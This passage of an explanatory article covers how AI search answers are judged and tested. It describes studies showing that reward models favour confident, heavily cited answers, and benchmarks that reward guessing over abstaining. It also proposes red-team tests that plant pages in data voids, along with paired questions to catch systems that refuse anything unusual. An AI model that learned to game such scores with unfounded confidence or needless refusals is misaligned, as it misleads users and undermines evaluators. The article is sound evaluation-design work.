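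Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who had put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search. Voters tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Citations to irrelevant pages were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations to supporting pages (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). In an otherwise even contest, one extra unit of either on the study's scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

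The study can't show that irrelevant citations caused people to prefer the answers containing them, since those answers may have been better in other ways. But training a reward model on these votes would do little to teach it to distinguish a citation that supports a claim from one that doesn't.

Experts seem to judge citations differently from ordinary users. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions and could open the cited sources. These judges slightly preferred answers with fewer citations but a wider variety of sources. Their difference from ordinary users could be explained by each of three things: their knowledge, their access to the sources or the scientific subject matter.

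Developers often replace human judges with language models, which are cheaper. The four models that Hou and colleagues tested had no access to the sources, yet their judgments favored varied citations more strongly than the experts' did. That preference would be risky on the open web, where copied pages can pass for varied sources.

Reward models can also directly penalize expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available reward models, including the leader on a widely used ranking, on math and general knowledge questions. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

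A stock phrase like this contains no information about the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how reward models would treat "only the manufacturer makes this claim". The companies that run the big search systems may also use better reward models than the public ones. Still, Fein and colleagues partly fixed the bias by finding the pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones and removing it before the model calculated its score. The reward models then tended to prefer direct answers on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers on those they had got wrong, which is roughly what a developer would want.

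### Rewarding a model for holding back

Tests with known answers have a simpler bias toward guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four leading benchmarks, none of which gives credit for abstaining. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model trained on such scores will learn to guess.

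The obvious remedy is to penalize wrong answers, as the scoring rule with a confidence threshold does. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes training that does this and treats abstention as a proper choice. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for abstaining when a question leaves out necessary information, but also penalizes it for abstaining when the question is complete.

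This kind of training works only if the developer knows which questions are answerable. For a search system, that depends on the retrieved pages as well as the question. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses 2,000 answer pairs, including some for questions that the retrieved text can answer and others for questions that it can't.

Neither approach necessarily teaches a model to describe weak evidence. In the second, another language model grades each answer to a complete question as correct, incorrect or an abstention. An answer such as "The only page that uses this term comes from a company selling a treatment" doesn't clearly fit any of the three. A developer could instead train on the same question with different sets of pages. The model would be rewarded for answering when it has good independent pages, for saying where the claim comes from when it has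 only the seller's page, and for saying that it found nothing when it has no relevant pages. Because the question stays the same, the model couldn't earn the reward just by learning to distrust unfamiliar words.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its Claude models should convey neither more nor less confidence than they have and be skeptical of content from unreliable websites. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganized in October 2026, lists honesty and transparency as one of its five main values. But written rules will have little effect if the reward model gives confident answers higher scores.

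### Why average accuracy is a poor test

Most tests of search systems contain few data voids. SimpleQA, one of the most widely used, consists of 4,326 short factual questions written by experts. Tests like this include only questions with established answers, so a good source usually exists. Real use is also broader, with simple factual questions making up only 19.3% of what people asked in *Search Arena*.

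Common Sense Media's *Google Search* shows how much measured accuracy depends on the choice of questions. The organization, which rates media and technology for families, tested Google from May to July 2026 with accounts it had set up for children. AI Overviews were right 85–90% of the time on topics such as current officeholders and sports records. On news from the previous few days, they were fully accurate about 75% of the time. When a question contained a false premise, they rejected it only about half the time, compared with about 80% for AI Mode. One overview listed the final provisions of a children's online safety law, although no such law had been signed.

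An average score would hide this weakness. Suppose a test has 980 ordinary questions, of which the system gets 90% right, and 20 with false premises, of which it gets half right. Its overall score is 89.2%. If it accepted every false premise, its score would drop by only one percentage point, to 88.2%.

### A better set of questions

A good test would report each type of failure separately and include all five of Golebiewski and boyd's kinds of data void. It would also pair every hard question with a similar one that should get a different response, so that a system couldn't score well by refusing anything unusual.

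| Test question | Matched question | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| An invented gardening term that appears on one planted page | A real but obscure term that appears on one reliable page | Whether the system can distinguish a planted page from thin but honest coverage |
| The outcome of a vote that never took place | The outcome of a real vote the same week | Whether it rejects false premises without rejecting true ones |
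| A neutral question about a planted claim | The same question in the planted page's own words | Whether the manipulator's wording makes the system more credulous |
| A claim on five pages that copied each other | A claim on five independent pages | Whether it counts copies as confirmation |
| A question in English | The same question in a language with few pages on the subject | Whether it notices that its evidence is weaker |

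For each question, testers should record whether the system stated the claim as fact, attributed it to a source, corrected it or gave no answer. They should also save the ordinary links for comparison, which Guerra and colleagues did not do.

Planted claims must be harmless, because real searchers may find them. On the public web, this rules out the medical and financial claims that matter most. A search company could test those safely by adding pages that make them to a private copy of its index. The questions also go out of date, because once researchers publish them, articles about the test start to fill the voids. Testers therefore need to keep some questions secret and write new ones regularly.

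Testers need about 200 different questions for each system or condition to have a good chance of telling a 20% failure rate from a 10% one. Running 20 questions ten times each isn't a substitute, because testers would mostly learn how the system handles those 20.

### Asking the same question again

Testers still need to run each question more than once. When Common Sense Media repeated identical history questions, 43% of the responses differed in accuracy, depth, perspective or some other way the testers considered important. In response to a question about who created the first accurate world map, one overview focused on European cartographers and another included a wider range of people.

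Some of those differences may be harmless, but whether an answer appears at all can also vary. The testers found that the same message about a personal crisis could bring up a hotline, a list of links or nothing. Testers should count a missing overview as a result, because leaving those runs out would hide how often the system gives no answer.

The sources these systems cite also change when the same query is repeated. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI's search system the same 200 queries on each of three consumer topics, repeating them daily for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals. The cited websites varied substantially even though the pages were largely stable, so the systems caused most of the variation. In one sample about running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World 6%, but the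 margins of error overlapped.

Sielinski works for a company whose business is measuring this sort of visibility, but the need for repeated samples is clear from his data. Hu and colleagues found that an overview and a featured snippet on the same page disagreed 33% of the time, but Sielinski cites this figure as the share of queries for which overviews appear inconsistently.

The number of runs a test needs depends on how rare the failure is. If a system repeats a planted claim in 30% of runs, a single run will miss it 70% of the time, and ten independent runs will all miss it about 3% of the time. If the system repeats the claim in 5% of runs, testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even that rate matters for a popular query, since a million searches would produce about 50,000 wrong answers.

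### What outside auditors can see

Outsiders can plant pages, vary the wording and repeat queries without a company's help. They can measure how a system fails, but not how many people the failure affects, because they don't know how often real people ask the questions they test. To measure that, they need a representative sample of searches, the overviews Google showed or withheld for each one, and a record of when Google's systems changed. Without such a record, researchers discovered only by accident that Google had switched off its low-quality banner.

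Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request some of this internal data from very large platforms and search engines, including Google Search, through a national regulator. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as those to public health or elections. Research on false medical overviews should qualify, but research on a hoax about hot dogs probably wouldn't. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, and it could plausibly argue that details of its ranking and quality checks would help manipulators. This right to request data covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, so researchers can't use it to get data from a smaller chatbot that searches the web.

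Privacy is a harder obstacle, because the queries most likely to lead into data voids are also among the most revealing. A search for a private person's name plus an accusation may identify both the searcher and the subject. Google could avoid releasing such queries by running the auditors' checks on its own computers and giving the auditors only the totals. The auditors would then need a way to confirm that Google had run the checks on the full sample.
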